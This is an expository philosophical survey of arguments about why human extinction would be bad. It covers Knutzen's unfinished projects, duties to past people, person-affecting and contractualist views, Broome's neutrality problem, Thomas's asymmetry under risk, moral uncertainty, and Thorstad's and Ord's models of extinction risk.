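The philosopher Jonathan Bennett denied that the happiness of possible people is a reason to create them, but he still wanted humanity to continue. In 1978 he wrote that it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon, because it involves "long-term endeavours that aren't yet complete". He treated this as a personal preference that others need not share. *Unfinished Business* (Knutzen 2023), which quotes Bennett's remark, tries to turn the preference into a reason that other people should accept.

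Knutzen distinguishes two kinds of value. Friendship and happiness have *perpetuation-value*, because it is good for them to go on and they are never finished. Science also has *progress-value*, because people can get closer to its goal, the systematic understanding of nature, or even reach it. Knutzen thinks art seems to lack such a goal, and cites Picasso's reported remark on seeing the cave paintings at Lascaux, "We have learned nothing in twelve thousand years."

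If humanity went extinct soon, science would end when it had barely started. Our ancestors took about a million years to move from one type of stone tool to the next, but we went from discovering cells to editing genes in only a few centuries. Knutzen does not think we should continue merely because we have begun, since finishing a project is worthwhile only if its goal is worthwhile.

He excludes justice from the reasons for humanity to continue. We should make sure that nobody goes hungry, and this is more urgent than launching another space probe. But we owe people food only if they exist, so this duty gives us no reason to ensure that there will be people to feed. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might give us such a reason. Parfit, by contrast, listed progress towards a just world among the achievements that extinction would prevent.

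To show that this value differs from welfare, Knutzen compares two futures in which people are equally happy on average. In one, humanity lasts a long time but achieves little that is new. In the other, it dies out sooner but fulfils its cultural potential. The longer future contains more total happiness, but he thinks that the shorter one is more meaningful and that this gives us some reason to choose it. He leaves open how much weight that reason should have.

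Knutzen raises an objection to his own view. People could form a chain of lights across the Earth that would make a beautiful pattern from space, but this would be pointless if nobody ever saw it and taking part did the participants no good. The pattern of human progress over thousands of years might seem equally pointless. He answers that science is organized around something worth having and gives meaning to the lives of those who take part. This answers much of the objection, but the meaning that scientists find in their work is plausibly part of their own welfare. If we set aside that meaning and every practical benefit of science, all that remains is that somebody understands nature, and people disagree about how much that is worth. The Americans in Coleman and colleagues' survey who regretted the loss of human progress may have been thinking of medicine as much as of physics.

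It is also unclear whether a history can be meaningful in the way a life can. Masny (2025) argues in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures* that if the two are analogous, meaning gives us reasons to prevent extinction that differ substantially from those Knutzen describes. In discussing individual lives, Knutzen quotes the philosopher Susan Wolf's view that once a life is meaningful enough, a person may have no self-interested reason to want more meaning in it. If the same is true of humanity, a history that already includes the theory of evolution and the abolition of legal slavery might be meaningful enough, which would make extinction now less of a loss.

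Mortality does not weaken Knutzen's account, which he illustrates with a relay race that lasts for several lifetimes. The early runners are as vital to the result as those who finish, and they share in the victory although they are dead by then. Humanity's eventual end does not weaken the account either, because a project that people can complete does not require endless time. On this account, humanity should complete its important work before it ends, and a later end is better only while valuable work remains. Knutzen accepts that this reason for preventing extinction would disappear if humanity ever completed all its worthwhile projects, and he offers it as one reason among several.

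He pictures the later runners as human, but if all that matters is that somebody eventually understands nature, an AI could do that after wiping out humanity. To avoid that conclusion, the account would need something like Finneron-Burns's point that it can matter to us that humans are the ones who achieve these things.

### Obligations to past people

Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard also start from the past, but they focus on what the living owe the dead. As Fanciullo summarizes their 2020 argument, people in the past made grave sacrifices for later generations and for the long-term future of the species. Those sacrifices will be worthwhile only if later generations exist and have lives worth living, so we wrong the people who made them if we let humanity die out.

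This argument is attractive because it relies on people who have actually lived, so it avoids the question of whether merely possible people can have claims on us. It assumes that the living can wrong the dead, which Epicurus would have denied but most people accept when they keep a promise to a dying friend. Knutzen is sceptical of such backward-looking reasons. At the least, they don't cover the many sacrifices that have already achieved their purpose. A soldier who died in 1944 so that his children could live in freedom did not die in vain if they grew up free, even if humanity ends in 2034. The argument works better for people who made sacrifices for something still to come, such as a lasting peace between nations.

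Individual mortality does not weaken this argument, since the people to whom we have the obligation are already dead. The eventual end of humanity is more of a problem. If humanity must last for ever for a sacrifice to be worthwhile, then every such sacrifice was futile from the start, and preventing extinction this century would not change that. Kaczmarek and Beard need a less demanding test. Perhaps a sacrifice becomes worthwhile once enough people have benefited from it, or becomes more worthwhile with each generation that benefits. If there is a threshold, we might one day fulfil our obligation, and later generations could let humanity end without wronging those who came before. If each generation adds to the sacrifice's worth, a later end would be better as long as the additional lives were good.

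### Rational activity

Another proposal is that extinction would be bad because it would end rational activity, including thinking, planning and acting for reasons. In *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?*, Clifton (2025) examines this proposal as a replacement for the utilitarian view, which faces two objections. Many people think that we have reason to make people happy but no reason to create happy people. They also think that losing a utopian future would be terrible while losing a dystopian one would not, yet a dystopia could contain more total happiness. For example, a trillion lives worth 1 unit of happiness each add up to more than ten billion lives worth 90 units each.

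Clifton reports "regretfully" that rational activity is open to similar objections, which he thinks are harder to answer. We have reason to help existing people become rational, for instance by educating them, but this does not seem to give us a reason to create new people who would be rational. A dystopia full of clever, oppressed people might also contain more reasoning than a small utopia. One reason to think these objections are more damaging here is that a happy life is at least good for the person who lives it, while it is less obvious that reasoning well is good for someone who is miserable.

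Clifton's objections don't depend on mortality or cosmic fate. Other reasoners replace those who die, and a process that must eventually stop can still be worth continuing. The main problem with the proposal is that it favours a later end even when that would not be better. If rational activity were valuable wherever it occurred, a later end would be better because it would allow more of it, however badly people's lives were going.

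### Fanciullo's challenge

Frick and the others could avoid that result by treating humanity's value and the quality of people's lives as separate considerations. Fanciullo calls theories of this kind *additional value views*, because they add something to the value of welfare. He objects that nobody can say how much they add. He compares them with the *welfare aggregation view*, which is in effect the total view applied to future lives. To keep violent deaths out of the comparison, he imagines an extinction in which people stop being born.

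If all future lives would be miserable and could never improve, Fanciullo thinks extinction would clearly be better. He expects defenders of additional value to agree, and to say the same if every life would be barely not worth living. If every life would be barely worth living, survival would be better. He then considers changing the lives one at a time from barely worth living to barely not worth living. Survival must stop being better than extinction at some point, and he asks where.

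A small calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose there will be 1,000 future lives, each worth either +1 or −1, and that humanity's continued existence adds a value V. If k of the lives are bad, survival is better than extinction when

(1,000 − 2k) + V > 0, or k < 500 + V/2.

On the welfare aggregation view, V is zero and survival is better with up to 499 bad lives. The limit rises to 549 if V is 100 and to 649 if V is 300. Fanciullo sees no principled way to choose among such figures.

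A defender might say that humanity has its additional value, V, only when the total welfare of future people is not negative. Fanciullo answers that V would then determine whether humanity was worth preserving only when good and bad lives cancelled out exactly, so it would hardly be worth including.

Or a defender might say that some outcomes are too different to rank precisely. Parfit suggested that neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius, but that they were not exactly equal either, since one more good paper would not have put Einstein ahead. Extinction and a slightly unhappy future might be related in the same way. But if a future in which every life is barely bad is definitely worse than extinction, there must be a point where imprecise comparisons end and definite ones begin. Fanciullo thinks any choice of that point would also be arbitrary.

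He does not claim to have shown that humanity lacks additional value. There may be a correct figure for its weight, but he thinks we should be suspicious of a value whose weight we can't discover, especially when the welfare aggregation view gives clear answers.

This is too strict a standard. People who value both privacy and security cannot say exactly how much of one is worth how much of the other, but nobody infers that one of them is worthless. The welfare aggregation view also requires an uncertain comparison. It gives clear answers only once someone has decided how much happiness makes up for how much suffering, and people disagree about whether any amount of pleasure could outweigh an hour of torture. Its answer in Fanciullo's example is clear because of the assumption that every life is worth either +1 or −1.

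Fanciullo's later paper, *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025), separates *outright value views*, on which humanity's survival always adds value, from *conditional value views*, on which it adds value only under certain conditions, such as people flourishing. It concedes that the recent objections create problems for outright views, but many conditional views avoid those objections entirely, though they face a separate challenge.

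A conditional value also need not be tiny. It may seldom determine whether survival is better than extinction, but it can greatly affect how much better survival is, and so how much we should do to secure it. In the example, if 300 of the 1,000 lives are bad, total welfare is 400. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is then worth 4 units on the welfare aggregation view. If humanity's survival adds another 2,000 units whenever total welfare is not negative, the same reduction is worth 24. Oddly, though, when good and bad lives are evenly balanced, making a single life slightly worse would remove all 2,000 units. A defender could avoid this by having the additional value shrink gradually as lives get worse, but would then have to say how quickly, which again raises Fanciullo's complaint about arbitrary figures.

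The dispute matters most for futures in which life is barely tolerable or worse. If people's lives will be good, welfare and the additional values all favour survival, and someone who accepts both has more reason to prevent extinction than someone who accepts only one. People who, like Bennett, deny that the happiness of possible people is a reason to create them cannot accept Fanciullo's preferred alternative. If they also gave up the value of humanity or its projects, their only reason to prevent extinction would be the harm it does to people who exist.

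## Whether people who may never exist count

Narveson had denied before Bennett that a possible person's happiness is a reason to create that person. Critics of utilitarianism used to object that it would oblige couples to have as many children as they could, so long as the children would be happy on balance. Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, answered that the theory requires us to make people happy, which is different from creating happy people. He gave the idea its best-known wording six years later, when he wrote that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people", which Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, takes as the clearest statement of what most of us think.

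Narveson illustrates the difference with a king who tells the people of Fervia that Fervians are about to become much happier. He says this because a city of blissful Martians will soon join the country. The average happiness of Fervians will rise, but nobody who heard the announcement will be any happier. Narveson thinks the birth of a happy child is similar. The child may please its parents or benefit the public, and those are reasons to have it. But the child isn't happier than it was before its birth, because it didn't exist then.

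Yet Narveson also thinks that a couple have a duty not to have a child who they know would suffer all its life from a painful hereditary disease. Together these judgements make up the *procreation asymmetry*: we have reason not to create miserable people but no reason, for their sake, to create happy ones. He explains the asymmetry by arguing that we can break a duty to relieve suffering only if somebody suffers. A couple who have the sick child cause suffering they could have prevented, but when a couple decide against having a happy child, there is nobody they have failed. Bennett (1978), in *On maximizing happiness*, similarly says that creating a miserable person is wrong because there will be "real misery for an actual person".

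Bennett's explanation is incomplete, because creating a happy person also leads to real happiness for an actual person. Narveson fills the gap by comparing happiness to promises. We have a duty to keep our promises, but no duty to make as many as possible. The comparison works if happiness matters only because existing people have a claim on us to promote it. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart, whom Narveson quotes, thought that happiness mattered even without such a claim. He preferred a universe with two million happy beings to one with a million equally happy beings, though he admitted that he didn't know how to argue with someone who felt otherwise. Narveson calls this preference a matter of taste, and he accepts the implication for extinction, that a universe with people in it is not, as such, morally better than one without them. He allows that people might have a duty to have children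 if the existing population would otherwise suffer, which might well be true of the last generation.

### The non-identity problem

Suppose a woman can have a child now, while her life is chaotic, or wait ten years and have a child who will be much happier. She doesn't wait, and her child has a life that is hard but worth living. Most people think she had a reason to wait. But waiting would not have made this child happier, because a different child would have been born instead. The *non-identity problem* is the difficulty of explaining why her choice seems worse when it was worse for nobody.

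Large policies work in the same way. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, uses climate change as an example in *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good as “deaths prevented”*, a dialogue between two sides of his mind. He points out that a world that limits warming will eventually contain completely different people from a world that doesn't, because any large change affects when people conceive. If the people born in the hotter world have lives worth living, they can't complain that we should have acted, since they would never have existed if we had.

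### Versions of the person-affecting view

The narrowest version, which Bostrom uses, counts only people alive now. It gives the date of birth an importance that few people would accept. If someone buries a bomb under a nursery school and sets it to explode in ten years, the harm to the children who will be there counts for nothing today on this view, because none of them has been born. The harm will begin to count as the children are born, so people who hold the view can predict that they will later regret ignoring the bomb.

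Counting all actual people, present and future, avoids this result. In *A world without us*, Glannon holds that people who will actually live in the future have the same interest in avoiding suffering as people alive today, while merely possible people have no interests. But who will actually exist depends on what we do. If a couple have a miserable child, they have harmed an actual person. If they decide against it, there is no actual child for whose sake they refrained, so it is hard to explain why their decision was right.

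In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) describe a parent who tries to follow the attitude to risk of whichever child will exist. A child born in the parent's twenties is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy, and will grow up cautious. A child born in the parent's thirties is certain to be fairly satisfied, but will grow up to love risk. The cautious child's attitude favours having had the later child, and the bold child's attitude favours having had the earlier one, so either choice turns out to be wrong.

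We can keep the answer from shifting by counting only people who will exist whatever we choose. But a large decision soon changes who is born (the non-identity problem), so this rule would count hardly anyone who isn't already alive. *Wide* person-affecting views solve this by comparing how well off later people would be under each choice, even if they would be different people. If about ten billion people will be living in 2100 under either of two policies, the policy under which people are happier is better, even if it leads to a different ten billion. On these views, the woman has a reason to wait and governments have a reason to protect the climate, but adding extra happy people still doesn't make an outcome better.

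The table applies these versions to three ways humanity might end, with the total view for comparison. In the third case, everyone lives out a comfortable life and nobody minds being among the last people.

| Who counts | A disaster kills everyone tomorrow | A disaster kills everyone in fifty years | Everyone freely stops having children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now | All the victims | Only the minority of victims who are already alive | No loss |
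| Everyone who will actually exist | All the victims | All the victims | No loss |
| Everyone who will exist whatever we choose | All the victims | Few victims beyond those now alive if we decide today, but all of them if we decide just beforehand | No loss |
| Later people stand in for one another | All the victims | All the victims | No loss |
| Everyone who could exist (total view) | All the victims and all later generations | All the victims and all later generations | All later generations |

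The versions agree about voluntary childlessness and about a disaster tomorrow, but differ about a disaster in fifty years. At the present birth rate, about 6.6 billion people will be born in the next fifty years, and everyone alive today will by then be at least fifty or dead. Someone who counts only people alive today ignores most of the victims and counts only the later years of the rest. The choice between versions therefore greatly affects how much people should spend now on dangers that may be decades away.

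Extinction through voluntary childlessness helps distinguish the theories, but Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think it is unlikely because so many people want children and heterosexual sex. They note that Les Knight, who founded the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, doesn't expect the movement to succeed, since everyone on Earth would have to comply and there could be no accidental pregnancies.

### What existing people want

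The subtitle of Bostrom's paper refers to "considerations for existing people", and one critic objected that this isn't the same as a person-affecting view. Many person-affecting views also count people born later. And existing people care about more than their own years of life. The critic predicted that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone in the world became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. Even a theory that counts only the living can take such concerns into account.

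Bostrom replied that governments are closer to serving their current citizens than to weighing the interests of everyone who might ever live. They spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on amenities for people today, and they leave large debts to later generations. The critic agreed that governments care less about later people, but pointed out that this is very different from being indifferent to extinction so long as the living are happy. That seems right, because parents who spend more on themselves than on their grandchildren's education would still be horrified to learn that they would never have any.

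### Contractualism

Some philosophers deny that possible people count because of their view of what makes an act wrong. In 2017, Finneron-Burns gave a contractualist answer to the question of what would be wrong with human extinction. Contractualism, as T. M. Scanlon developed it, holds that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject, and that people can reject a principle only because of how it would affect individuals such as themselves.

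She considers four reasons for thinking extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatize them psychologically. She accepts only the last two. People who are never born can't object to anything, and living people can object to the loss of civilization only so far as they suffer from it. Killing everyone would therefore be wrong for the same reason as other killing. If everybody freely chose to have no children and nobody suffered, humanity could end without anyone having acted wrongly.

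In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) reply to Finneron-Burns and Frick, who both deny that preventing happy lives makes extinction wrong. Beard and Kaczmarek argue that neither philosopher's moral theory rules out a claim to be brought into existence. One can defend such a claim with Parfit's suggestion that being brought into existence can be good for a person. A happy person has a reason to favour a principle that requires people to continue the species. But if we let humanity end, nobody will have that claim, so a contractualist has to decide whether a claim can count against an act that ensures no one ever has it.

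Contractualists also usually compare people's objections one at a time instead of adding them up. This prevents many small benefits from outweighing one person's agony, which is much of the theory's appeal. It also makes it hard to explain why killing eight billion people is so much worse than killing eight thousand, because each victim has the same objection in both cases.

### Broome's problem for neutrality

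Narveson's slogan is about what we ought to do. John Broome, an Oxford philosopher and economist, asks whether it can also be true of which outcomes are better. The *intuition of neutrality*, as he calls it, is that adding a person to the world makes it neither better nor worse, provided that the person's lifetime wellbeing falls within some wide range between a bad life and a superb one. Broome notes in *Climate Change and Population Ethics* that many people who feel this way also feel that extinction would be very bad, although extinction is only an extreme fall in population; the two feelings can't both be wholly right.

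Three outcomes show the difficulty. The numbers stand for lifetime wellbeing, and the neutral range runs from 10 to 90.

| Outcome | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | never exists |
| B | 80 | 20 |
| C | 60 | 60 |

"Neutral" can't mean "equally good". If adding the woman at 20 and adding her at 60 were both exactly as good as not adding her, it would make no difference whether she lived at 20 or at 60, and it plainly does. So Broome tries a weaker meaning, that the outcomes are too different to rank. He compares this to the choice facing a young Frenchman, described by Sartre, who had to either look after his mother or join the Free French. Neither option was better, but they weren't exactly equal either.

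On this weaker meaning, B is not worse than A. C is better than B, because the same two people have more wellbeing in total and share it equally. So C can't be worse than A. But the man has a quarter less wellbeing in C than in A, and the only other change is the supposedly neutral addition of a second person. Something bad plus something neutral ought to be bad. Broome calls this kind of neutrality *greedy*, because it swallows up the harm to the man.

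Greedy neutrality has very large effects when populations change a lot. Broome cites an estimate that climate change will be killing about seven million people a year by 2100 if the world does little to prevent it. It will also change the number of people ever born, probably by far more than the number it kills. If that change is neutral, it may be so large that we can't call climate change bad. Broome finds this absurd and concludes that we must give up neutrality as a claim about better and worse.

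The most extreme case is a disaster that kills everyone, which would take decades of life from eight billion people and prevent perhaps 10^17 births. If those births are neutral in Broome's sense, their loss could mean that, despite the deaths, we can't say killing everyone is worse than letting humanity continue. People who hold that extinction is no worse than the deaths it involves want those deaths to count in full, so they can't rely on this kind of neutrality.

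Rabinowicz, in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, replies that the intuition is defensible if we interpret it correctly. This kind of reply has some merit, because greediness is common among options that are hard to compare. A small pay rise for nurses doesn't settle whether nursing is a better career than playing the violin. But killing eight billion people is a huge change, and a theory that leaves it unranked no longer fits the judgement that made neutrality attractive. Broome suggests that the slogan may still hold as a claim about responsibility. A couple who could make the world better by having a child might do nothing wrong by remaining childless.

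### Thomas on the asymmetry and uncertainty

A theory about what we ought to choose can treat the deaths separately from the missing births. Teruji Thomas (2019) tries to turn the asymmetry into such a theory in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, a talk at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. Thomas begins with small cases in which Adam stands for the present generation, and Eve, Cain and Abel stand for people who might come later.

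In one case, creating Eve, Cain and Abel gives Eve and Cain good lives and Abel a slightly bad one, and leaves Adam no worse off. Abel would have a complaint if he existed, but nobody would have one if he didn't. If only complaints matter, we ought not to create any of the three. By the same reasoning, we ought to bring about extinction, because some future lives are bound to be bad. Karnofsky raises the same worry with larger numbers. Suppose surviving gives humanity a 99% chance of a huge, flourishing civilization and a 1% chance of an equally huge dystopia. If bad lives count and good ones don't, it seems we should hope for extinction.

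Thomas avoids this by borrowing the philosopher Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require an action and reasons that only justify it. The good lives of Eve and Cain can't require us to create them, but they can justify going ahead despite Abel's bad life. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add a practical argument against seeking extinction to prevent future misery. Any given reduction in the chance of a miserable future does more good if it makes a good future more likely than if it makes an empty one more likely, and trying to hasten extinction by force could increase the misery.

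In another of Thomas's cases, all three later people would have good lives, but creating them would reduce Adam's welfare from ten to nine. On a *hard* view, Adam's generation ought not to create them, while on a *soft* view it may choose either way. A hard view therefore implies that people ought not to sacrifice more to prevent extinction than prevention is worth to those who will exist anyway, while a soft view allows them to sacrifice more.

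Thomas then works out a view that is both wide and hard, and says it is probably the most popular kind. To compare an outcome with a smaller one, we add up three things:

1. the difference in welfare for people who exist in both outcomes;
2. the difference in welfare between equal numbers of the people who exist in only one outcome;
3. the welfare of the extra people in the larger outcome, but only if it is negative.

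In Broome's example, this gives the verdicts most people want. We may choose either A or B, we ought to choose C over B, and we ought to choose A over C because of the harm to the man. But these verdicts don't form a ranking, since C beats B and B is as acceptable as A, yet A beats C. Thomas handles choices between three or more options with methods from voting theory, where majorities can produce similar cycles.

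Nobody can choose extinction or survival with certainty, so the theory also has to cover risk. The standard method, maximizing expected utility, doesn't directly apply because it requires a consistent ranking, which the theory doesn't provide. Thomas instead proposes three principles, each describing a change that should not affect which of two options we ought to choose. Suppose a coin toss decides what Adam gets under each option. The first change swaps his heads and tails outcomes under both options. The second swaps what Adam gets under both options with what Eve gets. The third doubles the number of people with exactly the same interests. From these principles Thomas proves that a theory's requirements when outcomes are certain determine its requirements under risk. For the wide, hard view, we only have to replace numbers of people and amounts of welfare with their expected values.

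Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving and, if it does, 10^16 people will live later, each with a welfare of 50. One policy raises the chance of survival to 91% and changes who is born, but doesn't affect how well later people live. It raises the expected number of later people by 10^14. If adding people with good lives counts for nothing, that increase has no value, and the policy can be justified only by how it protects people who exist anyway. Another policy leaves the chance of survival unchanged and raises the welfare of later people by 1%, from 50 to 50.5. That is worth 0.5 for each of the 9 × 10^15 people expected either way, or 4.5 × 10^15 in total. If welfare builds up evenly over a life of 73 years, this is about 20,000 times the welfare that everyone now alive would lose by dying today.

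A person who thinks there is no reason to create happy people may still have to care more about the distant future than about the present. Thomas says the asymmetry does make the long run less important in one sense. But many views of this kind require the present generation to make sacrifices to improve later lives, and most of them support reducing how many bad lives there are and how bad they are.

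The rule also has the odd consequence that we ought sometimes to reject a policy that prevents deaths now and adds only good lives later. Suppose the lives that the first policy makes possible would have a welfare of 40 instead of 50, perhaps because a civilization that only just survives is poorer. The expected average for later people then falls from 50 to about 49.9. Across 9 × 10^15 people, that slight fall outweighs the deaths that the policy prevents among people now alive, so under the rule we ought to reject the policy.

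### The costs of the total view

The total view avoids these ranking problems. It also explains why replacing unhappy lives with happy ones is good, even if different people live them. The utilitarian side of Karnofsky's debate with himself argues that people who call themselves neutral about adding lives are already committed to something like the total view. Suppose world A has five billion future people whose lives rate 8 out of 10. In world B, those five billion rate 8.1, and there are another five billion at 7. World C has ten billion people at 8. B seems better than A, since the original people gain and, on the neutral view, adding the others makes the world no worse. C seems better than B, since the worse off gain much more than the better off lose. It follows that C is better than A, even though the only difference between them is five billion extra people.

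Someone who accepts greedy neutrality can reject the first step, because adding five billion people may cancel out the small gain to the others. Someone who accepts the total view doesn't need to reject it, but has to accept much stranger comparisons. If only the sum of welfare matters, then for any population of very happy people, there is a better, sufficiently large population in which every life is barely worth living. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. The opposing side in Karnofsky's dialogue with himself gives a harsher example. One world has 10^18 people with a welfare of 80 each. Another has 10^18 people in torment, at minus 80 each, and a crowd of people at 1 each. On the total view, the world with the torment is better if the crowd exceeds 1.6 × 10^20 people.

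The total view also conflicts with ordinary practice. When governments value safer roads, they count the people saved but not their descendants. Broome knew of no economist who had included them. If extra lives have value, these descendants will usually matter far more than the people saved. On the total view, a one-in-a-million chance of securing 10^16 future lives is also worth more than the whole present population, so the view could in principle justify sacrificing everyone alive for that chance.

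Giving less weight to wellbeing the later it comes would make these numbers manageable, but Broome thinks this is not credible. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a single death in Caesar's wars in Gaul would be as bad as about 400 million deaths in the Second World War.

Philosophers have looked for a theory, which Parfit called Theory X, that avoids all such results. Karnofsky reports that they have instead proved that the judgements people most want to keep contradict one another. If so, an absurd implication is a weak objection to any one view, because its rivals have absurd implications too.

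### Whether non-identity leaves only the living

Decker uses non-identity to justify consulting only people alive now. He concedes that people who would be born in a world without AGI would refuse to gamble on it. But they would exist only if we made the particular choices that led to their births, so he argues that fairness would require consulting everyone who could ever have existed, and that this would be utilitarianism.

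Another option is a wide view, on which we can consider how well later people will live without knowing who they will be or counting everyone who might have existed. For example, a city can build a school without knowing who its future pupils will be.

Decker's reasoning would also excuse serious harm to future people. Suppose a company can save money by storing poison in barrels that will leak in 150 years and cause agonizing disease. The savings change who has children and when, so nobody who falls ill would have existed if the company had stored the poison safely. By Decker's argument, the company has nobody to consult except the living. Hardly anyone would accept this. If the victims' lives were not worth living, the company would have acted wrongly even under the asymmetry.

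Decker needs the asymmetry, which supports his claim that people who never exist lose nothing. Non-identity doesn't support it, because it concerns which people will exist, and after extinction there won't be any. But the asymmetry also applies to his argument that anyone who thinks numbers matter will favour AGI because it would help humanity spread across the galaxy. One of his readers replied that if we judge by what happens to the living, the billions who might live across the galaxy matter as little as the generations lost to extinction, and bringing forward the deaths of everyone alive becomes "a really big deal".

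### Choosing under moral uncertainty

A reader may reasonably be unsure which view is right. One method treats moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty. We estimate how likely each view is to be true, weight each option's value under that view by that probability, and choose the option with the highest expected value.

A donor might have to choose between saving 10,000 people from disease and reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million. If only people now alive count, reducing the risk saves 8,200 lives in expectation, so fighting disease is better by 1,800 lives. On the total view, with 10^16 future lives at stake, reducing the risk is better by about ten billion lives. Under this method, the donor should reduce the risk unless the total view has less than about a one in 5.5 million chance of being true. Nearly everyone who takes the question seriously would give it a higher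 chance than that.

This result assumes that a life saved on one theory is worth the same as a life created on the other, but neither theory includes a way to convert between the two values. We could instead assume that the choice matters equally on both theories, so that the gap in value between the better and the worse option is the same size on each. The donor should then follow whichever theory seems more likely. This change of units raises the required probability of the total view from one in 5.5 million to one in two, and philosophers disagree about whether any choice of units is correct.

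Some theories don't assign outcomes amounts of value that can be multiplied by probabilities. A contractualist asks whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle, and Thomas's version of the asymmetry doesn't rank outcomes from best to worst. Making these views fit an expected value calculation favours theories like the total view, which already take that form.

The method also gives great weight to unlikely theories when their stakes are enormous. This troubles many people even when the theory favours survival, and other such theories favour extinction. If a donor thinks it even slightly possible that suffering outweighs everything else, then 10^16 future lives might be a very strong reason to welcome extinction. The donor's decision would depend on comparing two tiny probabilities that nobody knows how to estimate. Some philosophers raise a more basic objection, that a person's moral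 doubts don't affect what they ought to do, since someone who wrongly thinks cruelty might be permitted has no more right to be cruel than anyone else.

A different approach is to divide resources between the views. One can also imagine a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain over what to do. Either way, a view doesn't get the whole budget just because the most would be at stake if it were true. But the split is partly arbitrary, and a donor may end up supporting projects that work against each other. Karnofsky roughly favors dividing resources. If he had a billion dollars to spend and these were the only arguments, he would put a chunk of it into reducing existential risk, but probably less than half. He thinks this question matters little for advanced AI, because he believes the danger is large and neglected enough to deserve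 attention even on much lower estimates of how many people it affects. His doubts about extra lives matter to him mainly when the risk is very small.

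## How far later dangers reduce the value of surviving this one

The 10^16 future lives in the donor's calculation will exist only if humanity survives the present danger and every later one for a very long time. War, engineered disease or a technology nobody has yet imagined might end humanity much sooner than the Sun, which people often have in mind when they say that humanity will end anyway. If every century brings a substantial background extinction risk, avoiding one disaster only delays extinction until another. Humanity would then be like Joe in McMahan's example, who lost at most two months of life to the bus because a disease was about to kill him.

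### A steady risk

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad calculates how much time avoiding a disaster would buy. He starts from a simple model by Toby Ord. Every century that humanity survives is worth v, and in every century humanity goes extinct with probability r. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of its future is

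v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If the risk of extinction is 20% a century, the future is worth 4v, as much as four centuries of human existence. If the risk is 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave all later risks unchanged. If humanity survives the century, it gains the value of that century, v, and then has the same prospects as before, v(1 − r)/r. Together these come to v/r. The cut raises the chance of surviving the century by fr, so it is worth

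fr × v/r = fv.

The risk r cancels out. A given fractional cut removes more danger when the risk is high, but the future it protects is proportionally shorter. For example, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival from 80% to 82%. Survival is worth 5v, so the value of the future rises from 4v to 4.1v. Cutting a 2% risk by a tenth would also add 0.1v.

Thorstad concludes that even removing this century's risk completely would add only v, so a project that removes a trillionth of the risk is worth a trillionth of v, and lifting several people out of poverty might do more good. He also concludes that people who think the danger is greater should value each percentage point of reduction less. Taking one point off a 20% risk adds 0.05v, while taking one point off a 2% risk adds 0.5v. A point may be easier to remove from a large risk, but a higher estimate of the risk does not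 by itself strengthen the long-term case for prevention.

The result greatly reduces future generations' advantage in Parfit's comparison. At the present birth rate, a billion more years would bring 16 million future people for each person now alive. With a steady risk of 20% a century, surviving this century would bring only about eight. If those eight count, extinction would still be much worse than the deaths it involves, but not astronomically worse. As in Growiec and Prettner's model, the risk discounts the future in a way that births cannot offset.

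Later dangers matter much less for people now alive. A steady risk of 20% a century would take only two or three years off the forty that the average person has left. Thorstad accepts that some measures may be worth their cost even if we count only the benefits to people now alive.

### Growth and lasting protection

In the simple model, every century is equally valuable, but future centuries might have more people or better lives. If a century's value grows in proportion to the number of centuries from now, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v instead of 0.1v. The cut is worth 4.5v if value grows with the square of that number, and 60.5v if it grows with the cube, as it might if humanity spread through space in every direction. Thorstad doubts that such growth would last long, because demographers expect the world's population to shrink and, when the risk is high, expansion into space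 would have to begin soon to make much difference.

People might also set up institutions that reduce the risk in later centuries. But even if these cut a 20% risk by a tenth in every future century, the benefit would be only five-ninths of v. A cut of nine-tenths would be worth 45v, but Thorstad finds it hard to believe that anything people do now could reduce risk that much for millions of years.

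### If the danger is temporary

The answer changes most if the risk is high now but later falls sharply. Suppose it is 20% this century and 0.01% in every century afterwards. Surviving this century is then worth v/0.0001, or 10,000v, and the same two-point cut is worth

0.02 × 10,000v = 200v.

That is 2,000 times its value under a steady risk. This higher value depends on a short dangerous period and a very low later risk. The table shows the value of the two-point cut under other assumptions. The first column of values follows from Thorstad's formula, and the others are his own figures.

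| Later risk per century | 1 century of danger | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces it only for a weekend and can then expect a long and happy life, so it makes sense to spend heavily to survive the weekend. The other faces it for a whole year and will almost certainly die whatever happens this weekend, so it makes more sense to enjoy the time left.

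### Ord's case for a temporary danger

*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) argues that humanity is in the first of these positions. Ord thinks the dangerous period began with the atomic bomb, when human power first became a greater threat to humanity than nature. He estimates the chance of extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilization at about one in a hundred during the twentieth century and one in six during the twenty-first. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, which went unused only because a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. Ord puts the chance that the crisis would lead to nuclear war at 10% to 50%, but he thinks such a war would probably not have ended humanity.

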